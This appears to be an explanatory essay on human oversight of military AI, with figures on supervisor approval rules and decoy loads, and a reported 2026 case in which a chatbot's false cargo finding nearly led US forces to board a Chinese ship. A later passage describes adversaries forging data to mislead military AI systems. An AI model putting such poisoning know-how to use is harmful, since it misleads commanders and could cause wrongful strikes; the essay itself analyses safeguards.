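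| Rule | Mistaken shots that go ahead | Shots at real threats that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fire unless the supervisor objects | 60% | 98% |
| Fire only if the supervisor approves | 10% | 48% |

The same supervisor prevents two-fifths of mistaken shots if silence lets a shot go ahead, and nine-tenths if every shot needs approval. But requiring approval also lets through more than half of the real missiles, which would be unacceptable on a warship. If the supervisor could always answer in time, 20 per cent of mistaken shots and 95 per cent of proper ones would go ahead under either rule. If the supervisor had perfect judgement but still answered in time for only half the shots, half the mistaken shots would go ahead when silence allowed them, and half the proper ones would be blocked when approval was required. A faster radio link or a clearer display may therefore do more good than a better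 supervisor.

A human check also takes time that the sensor could use for more looks. In the earlier example of a nine-look deadline with a separation of 1 per look, the classifier was wrong 7 per cent of the time. If the check uses up the last three looks, the classifier must decide after six and is wrong 11 per cent of the time. To bring the error rate back to 7 per cent, the person must correct about 39 per cent of the classifier's errors, net of any new errors the person makes. At a separation of 0.5, the extra looks help less, so correcting 16 per cent is enough to make up for losing them. A human check therefore helps more against better decoys, as long as those decoys don't fool the person too.

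A large number of decoys can overwhelm the human checker too. If a missile defence has a separation of 2 and leakage of 10 per cent, it will flag about 25 objects as warheads when it faces a hundred decoys and one warhead. At ten seconds each, one operator would need about four minutes to check them, which might be possible while the objects are in space but not in the last minute before impact.

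A designer could save time by having a person check only the objects on which the classifier abstains. That would help with ambiguous objects but not with the best decoys, because the classifier confidently labels most of those as threats, so the person would never see them.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A military operation that takes longer to prepare leaves more time for a human check. Earlier in 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly described its cargo as nuclear weapons components. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes this account to a CNN report of 18 September, which cited four anonymous sources. Other outlets have repeated CNN's account but have not independently confirmed it.

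The error began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* says that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst did not notice, used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN's sources did not make clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

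According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined it more closely. They found that its contents came from an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

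Several people had presumably read the report before then, but reading a report doesn't test the evidence behind it. If three readers each independently caught 30 per cent of the errors that show in the text, together they would catch about 66 per cent. But if the text is fluent, correctly formatted and wrong only about the facts, they may catch none until someone checks the manifest. The standard format probably made this worse, because the chatbot's conclusion looked like any other analyst's finding.

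There is no sign that anyone planted false information to mislead the chatbot, but an adversary could try. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that as armed forces feed more public and commercial data into AI systems, forged documents and synthetic images become a way to attack their decisions. A reviewer who checked the sources would then find the same false information that misled the system. Only evidence from another source, such as a photograph of the cargo being loaded, could expose it.

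Human analysts also make such errors without AI, even with much more time. During the same war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Iran. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the people who build target lists ahead of possible conflicts had missed subtle changes in satellite pictures. They had also missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in a database. Semafor adds that AI would be unlikely to make this error. That may be true of the satellite pictures, but software that relied on the same incomplete database would have lacked the same information.

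Rules for checking AI output have not kept up with its use. In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove bureaucratic barriers. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the output. CNN's sources said that similar mistakes had happened before, and that the armed services have no common guidelines for catching AI errors when they identify and select targets. An analyst had already sent out the report about the ship as a finished product, so requiring only a person's sign-off would not have stopped it, but requiring someone else to compare its main claim with the original evidence probably would have.
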